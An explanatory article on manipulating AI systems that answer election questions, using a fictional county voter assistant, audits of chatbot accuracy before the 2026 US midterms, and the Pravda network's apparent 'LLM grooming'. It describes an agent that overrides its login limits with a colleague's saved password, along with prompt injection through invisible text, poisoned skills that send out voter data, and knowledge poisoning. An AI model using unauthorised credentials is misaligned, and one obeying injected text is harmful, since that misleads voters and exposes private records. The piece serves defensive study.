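# Manipulation of AI agents in elections and public information

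## How AI systems answer civic questions and why they attract manipulation

Manipulation of AI agents in elections and public information means deliberately corrupting what these systems read so that they give citizens false answers or act against the public body that runs them. Voters ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about deadlines, polling places and candidates. They also read AI summaries, the machine-written answers that search engines place above their links. Public bodies use similar software to answer residents and process documents. All of these systems use language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools to take actions, such as searching, opening files or sending messages.

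An outsider rarely needs to break into an AI system that answers civic questions in order to manipulate it, because the system routinely reads text written by strangers. A single example question shows where this makes manipulation possible.

### One question, from training to answer

In the fictional Alder County, the elections office runs a voter-information assistant on its website. The election is on Tuesday, November 3, and voters may request a mail ballot until seven days before it, October 27. In mid-October, a resident asks the assistant, "What is the last day to request a mail ballot?"

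The model's training ended months earlier. It was trained on many sentences about ballot deadlines in different states and past elections, which left it with a statistical tendency to write certain dates after certain words, but no table of current deadlines. Without looking it up, the model would give a date that sounds right, perhaps one from a bigger state or from 2024.

So the assistant searches first. Engineers call this step retrieval: fetching pages or documents at the time of a question so that the model can base its answer on them. Alder County's assistant looks in its knowledge base, the stored collection of documents from which a system retrieves (here the office's web pages, its notices and the state handbook), and also on the open web. Software has already cut the stored documents into passages of a few hundred words and turned each passage into a long list of numbers, in such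 a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question and compares the two. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The value approaches 1 when both texts cover the same subject in similar terms, whether or not the passage is true. A legal notice about "applications for absentee voting" may well score below a page that repeats the voter's question word for word but answers it wrongly. Web search engines add other measures, such as how many sites link to a page and how recent it is, but these are only rough substitutes for reliability.

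The software keeps the five best-scoring passages and drops the rest. They might be these:

1. The county's notice for 2026, with the deadline of October 27.
2. A county page that nobody took down after 2024, with the deadline of October 29.
3. The state handbook's rule: the seventh day before the election, without a date.
4. A newspaper article about a neighbouring state, where the deadline is October 23.
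5. A page on a site that someone registered two weeks ago, according to which officials have extended the deadline to November 2.

Next the software joins the operator's instructions, the five passages and the resident's question into one text, called the context, which is all the model has to work from when it writes an answer. The reply may give October 27, since the county notice and the state rule agree. But the fifth passage is the newest, its wording matches the question, and it claims to correct the others, so the model could also plausibly write "the deadline is now November 2". Either way, the resident sees one sentence with one date. If the clerk's denial of the rumour ranked sixth, it was left out of the context and cannot affect the answer.

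Commercial chatbots work in much the same way when they search the web. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from the newsletter Anchor Change, explains that they search for relevant facts, add what they find as context, and then respond. It concludes that people who understand how models retrieve information can shape the web that the models search.

AI companies now bypass the open web for some questions. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reviewed the leading providers' rules before the US midterms of November 2026, treating questions about procedure, results and candidates separately. OpenAI answers procedural questions with supplied election data, which is voting information that a vetted organisation compiles from election officials and delivers directly to an AI system. OpenAI's supplier is the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic shows a banner that sends users to TurboVote,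 a service of the same nonprofit. ChatGPT gets live vote counts from the Associated Press. For candidates and ballot measures, the policies mostly promise neutrality and accuracy, and there is no comparable data feed. The review did not test how well any of these measures work. VoteMate is a real counterpart to the Alder County assistant. According to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, it answers questions about a voter's actual ballot from local data and a short list of vetted sources.

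### When the assistant becomes an agent

The assistant described so far can, at worst, write a wrong sentence. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) note in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that a language model by itself has no memory, cannot initiate anything and can only respond to a prompt with more text. The software around the model turns it into an agent by bringing in information, carrying out actions, and adding memory, planning and checks. Lazar and Cuéllar call this software scaffolding.

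Suppose Alder County now gives its assistant such scaffolding, and it reads the office inbox, looks up registration records, and drafts and sends replies. The assistant works in a loop. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to open an attachment. Ordinary software opens the attachment and adds its text to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes the next request, and the loop repeats until the job is done. Each turn can bring in text from outside, and each can end in an action that a later correction does not undo.

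Memory in such a system is usually just saved text. After a conversation, the agent stores a note ("this resident votes by mail"), and the software puts the note back into the context weeks later. An agent can also load skills, which are reusable folders of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. A clerk who wants help with public-records requests might download a skill from a public collection instead of writing one.

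### Where an attacker gets in

The path through Alder County has four places at which hostile text or code can enter.

| Method | What the attacker does | In Alder County |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge poisoning | Plants false material in a store the system relies on: training data, a knowledge base or an agent's memory | Someone slips a forged notice into the county's document collection, where every later search can find it |
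| Retrieval injection | Gets text of their own, whether false claims or instructions, into the context at the moment of a question | The new site with the "extended" deadline ranks among the five passages |
| Prompt injection | Supplies text that the model treats as a command, although its writer has no right to give one | A letter to the office carries a line in invisible type that addresses the agent and not the clerk |
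| Skill injection | Places harmful instructions or code in a skill, so that the agent follows them as part of its work | The records-request skill contains one extra step, which sends voters' details elsewhere |

The categories overlap, and much of the confusion in public discussion comes from treating them as mutually exclusive. Planting a forged notice in the knowledge base is knowledge poisoning, and it also becomes retrieval injection when the system retrieves the notice to answer a question. An attacker using the open web may never touch a store that the county controls, so only retrieval injection applies. Poisoned training data can affect an answer even when the system doesn't search.

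Prompt injection is indirect when the command arrives inside a document or web page, often one that the system has retrieved. The false deadline of November 2 contains no command, so a filter that looks for stray commands would find nothing wrong with the page. A model that repeats the deadline is doing what its operator asked, but with false information. A hidden instruction to ignore the other four passages is a prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its context as one run of text, in which nothing firmly separates the operator's instructions from text written by others.

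Skill injection is similar to prompt injection, except that a skill is supposed to contain instructions. An agent that follows them is behaving normally, which makes a malicious instruction harder to spot. A malicious script can also do damage without the model ever reading it. One attack can lead to another. If a letter with invisible text gets the agent to save a false note, a temporary injection becomes poisoned memory.

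Experiments are needed to determine how often these attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a system does or says what the attacker wanted.

### Error, manipulation and unauthorised acts

A voter who gets a wrong date from an AI system cannot tell whether it was a mistake or someone planted it. AFP reported that when Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania, the model gave November 3 as the last day to request a mail ballot, a week after the true deadline. Nothing in AFP's account suggests that anyone had planted the date. Alder County's leftover page from 2024 could also mislead a resident without anyone intending it. Audits found many errors of this kind before the midterms.

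A wrong answer is the result of manipulation only if someone planted material to cause it. To prove manipulation, an investigator has to find the planted page or file and show that the answer drew on it, which requires a record of what the system retrieved. Even then, intent can be hard to prove, because a partisan site may publish a wrong deadline out of carelessness.

An agent can also do harm that no outsider asked for. For example, a clerk might tell the Alder County agent to confirm a deadline in the state's database. If the agent's own login fails, it might find a colleague's saved password and use it. The agent would have overstepped its authority while pursuing a legitimate task, even though nobody gave it a false document or a hidden command.

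Error, manipulation and unauthorised acts need different remedies. If a county's agent misused a password, for example, buying a better search engine would not fix the problem. Fresher sources and regular testing reduce error. To protect against manipulation, the office has to control who can add to or change the sources its system reads, and limit what the system will do based on what unknown people tell it. To limit unauthorised acts, it has to give the agent narrow permissions and have someone monitor how the agent uses them.

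### Why civic systems make good targets

An election's fixed date helps attackers, because a false deadline only has to go uncorrected for a few days, while a false claim about a product must survive months of scrutiny to be useful. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, citing work from 2014, notes that many voters turn to the country's established voting-advice tools only days before an election, and it expects the same of chatbots. Alder County can correct the record on November 4, but that will not help a resident who has already missed the deadline.

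Manipulation is also easier because registration, eligibility and voting procedures vary considerably from place to place and change between election cycles. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, stressed this difficulty in a study summarised in MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). There may be only two pages to contradict a false claim about Alder County's request deadline, one of them out of date, compared with thousands of correct pages for the date of a national election.

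Publishing costs almost nothing, and language models have made it cheaper. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that campaigns and influence operations already write pages for chatbots to pick up, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it." Such efforts include lawful campaigning as well as deceit, and the two are not always easy to tell apart.

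A search engine's list of links lets readers compare sources themselves and notice ones that look odd. A chatbot selects the sources for them and restates a doubtful page in the same even prose as an official one. Links under the answer help only readers who open them. Tim Chambers, whose firm tested seven chatbots before the midterms, told NPR that the chatbots' delivery was "very authoritative, very convincing," which worried him.

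Attackers who target agents in elections offices are after private data instead. An elections office holds addresses, signatures and dates of birth, and it must also open mail from anyone. If an agent handles both and can send messages, a stranger's message could trick it into sending that data out. The clerk it assists has the same access, but the agent may follow instructions hidden in a message as invisible text, which a clerk would not do.

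### Data voids

Several of these weaknesses combine in what researchers call a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that whoever publishes first dominates the search results. The void in the Alder County example is small because the county notice exists. If the office had not yet posted its 2026 page, the invented extension might have been the only passage with a 2026 date.

Local contests are full of such gaps. In *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for down-ballot races, which news organisations cover least. One voter, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. When he raised immigration in the Senate race, the chatbot could list the incumbent's record but had found less detailed material from her challenger, and it declined to substitute generic party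 positions. That was the right response, but it becomes less likely once somebody else has supplied the missing material. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) recounts that before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the national data protection authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson connects this with how little information the chatbots had on local parties.

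A void can also form suddenly when a new allegation appears. Reporters may need hours or days to check it, and in that time the allegation itself may be most of what an AI system can retrieve. Microsoft gave this explanation to AFP after its Copilot repeated a fabricated accusation against a Senate candidate in October 2026, saying that "limited reliable information" had been available at the time of the first query.

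Several major news organisations have unintentionally widened the gaps by blocking AI companies' software from collecting their articles, in a dispute over payment and copyright. Anchor Change argues that models searching for current political news therefore find more of the sites that do not block them, and propagandists have an incentive to keep their pages open.

### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

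Estimates of use in the United States differ by a factor of five. At the low end, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) puts the share of adults using chatbots for election information at 8 percent, based on a survey of 5,273 people from October 12 to 18. Of those users, 76 percent wanted to know where candidates stood, 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard, and 40 percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. That last group is about 3 percent of all adults. The resident of Alder County belongs to a small minority, but one that still includes millions of people.

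At the high end, two in five Americans told the nonpartisan National Conference on Citizenship that they had used AI tools to search for election information, including candidates or ballot measures, AFP reported. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since "AI tools" can include AI search as well as chatbots. Timing may matter too. According to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, the share who had used AI for at least one election task rose from 28 to 40 percent, and the share who had used it to learn about candidates for Congress and governor rose from 14 to 25 percent in two weeks. A rise that steep could reflect a late rush of interest or polling noise. Neither survey shows that 40 percent of voters rely on chatbots.

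Polls from earlier in the year also disagree. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that in May, 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that in April, 56 percent of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent did so at least occasionally. In the same poll, 63 percent were uncomfortable with the idea of letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

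All these numbers leave out people who read AI answers without ever opening a chatbot. When Americans want to check news about the midterms, 37 percent go first to an internet search and only 4 percent to a chatbot, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults. But search results now often begin with an AI summary, which gives an attacker a larger audience than a chatbot does. Sixty percent of Americans say they read these summaries, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue figure reported by MundoNow, and many of them would presumably tell a pollster that they had looked something up on Google.

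European surveys have asked more directly about voting advice. Erikson reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5 percent had already done so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use such advice in the parliamentary election of October 2025, also according to Erikson. In Scotland, which elected a new parliament in 2026, the University of Strathclyde found that 7 percent had used a chatbot to help them decide, including 13 percent of those aged 16 to 24. Using AI to look up election information is more common than asking it for voting advice. The think tank Demos commissioned a poll of 2,005 British adults in the week before the May vote, and one in five reported using an AI chatbot or AI search for election information, according to Local Government Lawyer. Opinium's *AI, elections and online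 misinformation* describes the poll's method. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 9 percent had used chatbots for political information in the 2024 general election, though that survey did not count AI search.

Trust in AI for civic information lags well behind its use. In the AP-NORC poll, 7 percent of Americans placed a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest share for any source listed. In the same poll, 49 percent had little or no confidence that AI information is reliable, down from 64 percent in 2024. The National Conference on Citizenship found more trust in AI on practical matters. Forty percent trusted it on when, where and how to vote, whereas 60 percent trusted it only a little or not at all to be unbiased about candidates. This is awkward because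 voters can act on a false deadline more easily than on a slanted candidate profile. People who use the tools are also less wary than the public at large. In a poll that Anchor Change conducted with the Rainey Center, a policy group, 59 percent of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted what they got.

A manipulated answer shows that a planted claim reached a screen, not that it affected a vote. To miss out on a ballot because of the false date, a resident of Alder County would have to ask the question, be told November 2, believe it, overlook the county's own notices and then put off the request until after October 27. Changing a voter's mind is harder still. Lazar and Cuéllar point out that radio, television and the internet each raised the fear of mass manipulation, that people seldom change their votes, and that an advantage one side finds in one election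 tends to be available to the other side by the next. However, Erikson cites an experiment in which some Canadians and Americans did change their planned vote after talking to chatbots instructed to argue for a party. Those chatbots had a whole conversation in which to persuade people. A planted page that appears in one answer has far less opportunity to do so, though one answer can be enough to give a voter the wrong date.

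## What chatbots told voters before the 2026 US midterms

Audits before the November 3, 2026 vote found errors in zero to almost 40 percent of chatbots' answers about elections, even though the auditors had planted no material for the chatbots to find. Nobody can tell that an attack worked unless it raises the error rate above this level. Most of the auditors let the chatbots search the live web, so some of the errors may have come from material that others had planted and nobody recognised.

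### Wrong answers about how to vote

Dewey Square Group, Tim Chambers's firm, put real voter questions to seven products for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. NPR reported the October results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all subjects, including candidates' records and who was ahead in the polls, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Asked about Michigan's 4th congressional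 district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Alder County can give the 5.9 percent some scale. Suppose the county has 100,000 adults, and Pew's shares for chatbot use (8 percent) and practical voting questions (40 percent of those users) hold there:

100,000 × 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.059 ≈ 189

Even without an attacker, about 189 residents would receive an answer that could make them lose their vote. If a planted page misled another fifty, the increase would be hard to notice. The estimate assumes that each resident asks one question and that the 5.9 percent refers to answers about logistics, which NPR seems to mean but does not say explicitly. It also assumes that residents use the seven products in the same proportions as the auditors did. That probably makes the number too high, since ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot and did better than Claude or Copilot.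 However, assuming one question per resident could make the number too low, because people who ask several questions are more likely to receive at least one such answer.

Anthropic objected to how IFPG tested Claude. IFPG ran part of the testing through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model automatically, and Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's answers through the API comparable to those on the website. That would resolve the objection if the study covered the same voting questions, but NPR's account gives no details of it.

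The same argument took place in 2024, after Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had more than 40 election officials and other experts test five models with 26 questions. They judged over half of the answers inaccurate, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Google complained that the testers had used the Gemini API and not the consumer app. Meta put the same questions to its consumer chatbot and said that most of the answers directed users to state election authorities, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. The companies have a point, because some safeguards are not part of the model's text. A test that collects only text will miss Claude's TurboVote banner, for example, though the banner does not correct a wrong date in the answer it accompanies.

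### Old rules, missing steps and Spanish

A larger test from June gives a better idea of where the errors come from. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) examined six models in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, Meta's Muse Spark and the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered 20 questions about each of ten states in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions that the researchers had checked with election officials, and five contained a false or misleading claim. The researchers wrote a complete answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible discrepancies, and seven analysts scored every answer by hand.

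Of the chatbots' answers to ordinary questions in English, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were correct on the main point but incomplete, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were false. GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete 89 percent of the time, Gemini's 84 percent, and the other four models' between 61 and 66 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues treat only the outdated and false answers, 12 percent in all, as materially misleading to voters. Their own scoring rules suggest a higher figure, because they define an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

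Several models often made the same mistake. For example, Arizona voters whose ballot signature did not match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini said five business days, which was the limit under an older provision that a newer law had temporarily replaced. As the researchers suggest, this was probably because the current rule was hard to find online. That is likelier than someone having planted the wrong deadline, though the same error in five companies' models can look planted.

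Voters who already know which rule to ask about also get better answers from chatbots. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials still count a ballot without one if the signature matches. When asked about this rule, chatbots mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the number in only 9 of 36 answers and explained the signature check in only 4 of those 9.

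Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55 percent overall. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 89 to 82 percent, and for Muse Spark from 61 to 38 percent. Outdated and false answers rose from 12 to 18 percent, but most of the decline came from answers that left out deadlines, exceptions and options. Even when asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete and accurate answer only 42 percent of the time in Spanish, 35 points less than in English. Fortune (2024) reported on an earlier test by Proof News and Factchequeado that also found a gap, with incorrect information in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43 percent of the English ones.

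Searching the web seems to help a lot. When a model cited no source, which probably means it had not searched, only a third of its answers were complete, and fewer than a tenth of those in Spanish were. But developers face a tradeoff, because searching also brings pages written by strangers into the model's context. In June the models mostly found good pages. Government sites made up 60 percent of their citations for ordinary questions, and no model showed a tendency to cite partisan sites. De la Fuente and colleagues add that this mix of sources shows no evidence of successful manipulation of training data, but that is weak reassurance because citations list what a model retrieved, not what it learned in training.

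The lowest error rates appear in States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. In September and October 2025, the nonprofit's researchers asked how to register in six states and when each would hold its primary and general elections. They found verifiable errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. In January and February 2026 they asked a longer list of questions, mostly about three of those states, and found no errors in 402 answers.

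Google's part of that improvement came partly from a change in format. Around February 2, it began to show only a list of links for many election questions, and such a list contains no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT wrote full answers throughout, so its zero errors are stronger evidence of accuracy, at least for these questions. But ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about governor's races, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 percent of all its answers.

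### Candidates and conspiracy theories

Forum AI, a start-up that tested eight models, reported the highest error rate before the midterms. It found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of answers to election questions, according to AFP. The models did worse on voting logistics than on candidates, and hundreds of times they attributed words to candidates, officials and observers who had not said them. When asked why voters should elect Representative Don Davis of North Carolina, Claude confused him with someone else and listed "former school superintendent" among his credentials. Forum AI's error rate is also the hardest to check, because AFP gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026).

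More is known about an earlier Forum AI study, from May, which put over 3,100 questions on subjects such as politics, health care and foreign affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained an error, and Grok's rate was almost 52 percent. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which experts had helped to build. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of those experts, describes the answers as "expert-judged", which seems inconsistent with grading by a model. Its headline also claims that chatbots are wrong 90 percent of the time, but that figure includes answers that have a clear partisan lean or cite foreign state media, so it is a poor measure of accuracy.

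The Brennan Center tested whether chatbots give in to people who believe in election conspiracy theories. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as sympathisers of theories such as rigged voting machines or fake ballots that appear after the polls close, and kept pushing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but one answer in three had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. Norden said many of the broken links led to federal government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He also noted that his team had not studied practical questions about how to vote, so its error rate should not be used to estimate how often chatbots get a deadline wrong.

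De la Fuente and colleagues found similar resistance. When asked leading questions, the models refuted the false claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1 and 2 percent respectively. They did worse where the press had done less checking. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, the collection of other people's completed ballots. The researchers suspect that the models rely heavily on existing fact-checks, which would make them less useful against new rumours. Norden is more optimistic, because conspiracy theories about elections keep returning to the same few themes. That argument is reasonable for claims about voting machines and mail ballots, but it doesn't cover an invented story about a single candidate, such as the one that several AI tools repeated in October. IFPG also found that chatbots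 generally cited less trustworthy sites when its questions repeated opponents' attacks on a candidate.

### Why the rates differ so much

In a British test before the 2026 Scottish election, Demos put 75 questions to five AI services and found factual errors in 34.1 percent of the answers, Digital Trends reports. ChatGPT's rate was 46.2 percent, and its errors included wrong election dates and invented candidates. The test's result is at the upper end of the range, but it looks less extreme next to the American audits given what each test counted (see table).

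| Test | Systems and questions | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026 (NPR) | Seven products, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026 (NPR) | Seven products, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models, voting rules in ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or false | 29% |
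| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models, voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or false | 12% |
| States United, early 2026 | Two products, mostly basic questions | Any verifiable error | 0% |
| Brennan Center, 2026 (Hendrix) | Major chatbots, conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | About 33% |
| Demos, 2026 (Digital Trends) | Five services, Scottish election | Factual errors | 34.1% |
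| Forum AI, 2026 (AFP) | Eight models, election questions | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

The length of the answers could account for much of the spread. If one factual error is enough to fail an answer, long answers fail more often than short ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 2 percent of individual facts wrong, and each error is independent of the others. The chance that an answer containing n facts has at least one error is then

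1 − 0.98ⁿ

That comes to about 6 percent for an answer with three facts and 33 percent for an answer with twenty. A chatbot could therefore score close to IFPG's 5.1 percent or the Brennan Center's one in three with the same reliability on each fact. Real errors tend to come in groups, so the true effect is probably smaller.

The questions differ just as much. States United asked when the general election was, one of the easiest election questions. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because the rules had recently changed or were before the courts, and they warn against treating the results as a national average. Among those ten states, the share of accurate and complete English answers ranged from 52 percent in Ohio to 82 percent in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each model each question only once per language, so repeating the test would give somewhat different numbers.

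Error rates also miss answers that mislead without saying anything false. Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst made this point in WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026). Her team found nearly 10 percent inaccuracy in 107 answers that ChatGPT gave on October 25, 2024, but she was more worried about correct answers that omitted important context.

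Two tests that used similar questions and counted similar faults produced similar results. IFPG found that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and de la Fuente and colleagues found 12 percent in English. The best available baseline for practical questions asked in English is therefore an error rate of roughly one in eight, though it varies widely between products. IFPG judged that a little under half of the wrong answers it found could mislead a voter into a serious mistake.

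### Supplied election data

Since so many errors come from old pages, an obvious remedy is to give chatbots current election data directly. Democracy Works monitors changes to the rules and delivers structured data through its API, with a labelled field for each fact. Alder County's record, for example, might list October 27 in the field for the mail-ballot deadline, so the chatbot wouldn't have to work out the date from five conflicting web pages.

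According to Democracy Works (2026), the data cover federal, state and local elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people and include voting locations, ballot information and identification rules. The organisation says it quickly passes on the change if officials have to move a polling place in an emergency on Election Day. The population limit excludes small places, where data voids are most likely.

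OpenAI and Democracy Works announced their partnership on May 27. In an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI said that the data were live in ChatGPT throughout the United States and across languages. Answers link to official sources. The Associated Press counts appear after polls close in the United States and Brazil. OpenAI does not explain whether the supplied data replace ChatGPT's web results or are added to the context alongside them. If both are in the context, a planted page with a deadline of November 2 could still compete with the correct date.

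Anthropic, which had announced a trial of such referrals in 2024, relied on its TurboVote banner instead. States United recommends such banners to other companies because they work even when the generated answer is wrong, although voters still have to click them. Google's switch to lists of links removed useful explanations along with false statements. The switch was also incomplete, as some written summaries returned later in February and AI Overviews was still generating text about candidates in October. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the answers included, among other things, that links made search easier to monetise, but a language model's output is poor evidence of its maker's motives. Google told AFP only that it had "strict quality and policy protections" for election topics.

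Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still testing them. Neither Microsoft nor SpaceX, the company behind Grok, published an election policy. Meta published one, but it does not mention the company's chatbot.

None of these audits isolates the effect of supplied data. States United finished collecting answers in February and de la Fuente and colleagues in June, before ChatGPT's new feed went live. IFPG did collect answers in October, but NPR's account does not separate answers collected before the launch from those collected after it, and part of the testing used an API that may have bypassed the feed. ChatGPT did better than Claude and Copilot in that test, but this does not prove that the feed helped, because GPT-5.5 had already come first in June, when 95 percent of its citations for ordinary questions were to government sites.

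Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) cites a May study in which AI models wrongly answered 31 percent of questions about election procedures or redistricting, and attributes the errors to the lack of a connection to authoritative data. That may well be right, but an error rate measured without such a connection cannot show how much the connection would reduce errors. Stanford researchers plan to compare VoteMate with leading general models, which will help, although VoteMate differs from them in more than its data. A more direct test would ask one consumer product the same questions many times with the connection on and off, then repeat the test with a false page among the search results.

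## The Pravda network and the dispute over whether it poisons chatbots

Since early 2025, researchers have argued over whether a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network deliberately feeds falsehoods to chatbots. The network is the most closely studied case of suspected mass manipulation, yet estimates of how often chatbots repeat its stories range from 5 to 33 percent. Much of that gap comes from researchers' choice of questions.

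### Many articles, few readers

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign influence campaigns, exposed the network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites only republish articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Software translates the articles and posts them on sites for particular countries, languages or subjects, including NATO and Donald Trump.

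By February 2025 there were 97 such sites, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). To estimate their output, researchers at the project, a US nonprofit, picked ten sites at random and counted the articles each published over 48 hours. The average was 213 per site, which they scaled up to more than 3.6 million articles a year for the whole network. The sample was small, and one Serbian-language site supplied over half of its articles, but it also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days. The estimate is probably the right order of magnitude, because DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted more than 3.7 million republished articles for a public dashboard.

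Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight followers, and the 12 working accounts on X all followed one another. The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and pictures overlap the text.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the Pravda network was most likely aimed at the programs that collect web pages for search engines and for training language models. It called the technique "LLM grooming", which means publishing in bulk to change what language models learn or retrieve rather than to reach human readers. Its researchers pointed to the volume of material, the sites' neglect of human visitors, and the search engine optimisation that VIGINUM had found on them. They also noted that the network dated from February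 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

The timing is weak evidence that the network was built to groom chatbots. A footnote in the same report dates its founding to early 2022, and NewsGuard gives April 2022, both before ChatGPT existed. Search engine optimisation was a way to reach people long before chatbots used search engines. The pages might also be bad just because they were made cheaply. The American Sunlight Project itself offered two other possible motives, which could operate alongside grooming. The operators may want to saturate the internet with pro-Russian material, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places.

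### Training or retrieval

A Pravda article could reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through a live search. People debating the issue in public have often failed to distinguish the two routes, although they leave different evidence.

A researcher would need to switch off web search and see whether the model still repeated the claim to show that training was responsible. Even then, the model might not have learned the claim from Pravda, because the network copies its articles from elsewhere. The strongest test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's pages.

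Retrieval is easier to demonstrate, because a researcher who has a record of the context can remove the Pravda page and ask again. Citations are weaker evidence, since a chatbot may cite a page that had little effect on its answer. Dates can also help show retrieval. In a NewsGuard audit published on March 6, 2025, a chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump and cited a Pravda article from February 20. No developer trains and releases a commercial model in two weeks, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching.

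### A third of answers, or a twentieth

That audit made the network famous. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had carried. It used three prompts for each story: a neutral question about the claim ("innocent"), a request for details that treated the claim as true ("leading"), and an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"), in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

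Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false story, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither. When asked why President Zelensky of Ukraine had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

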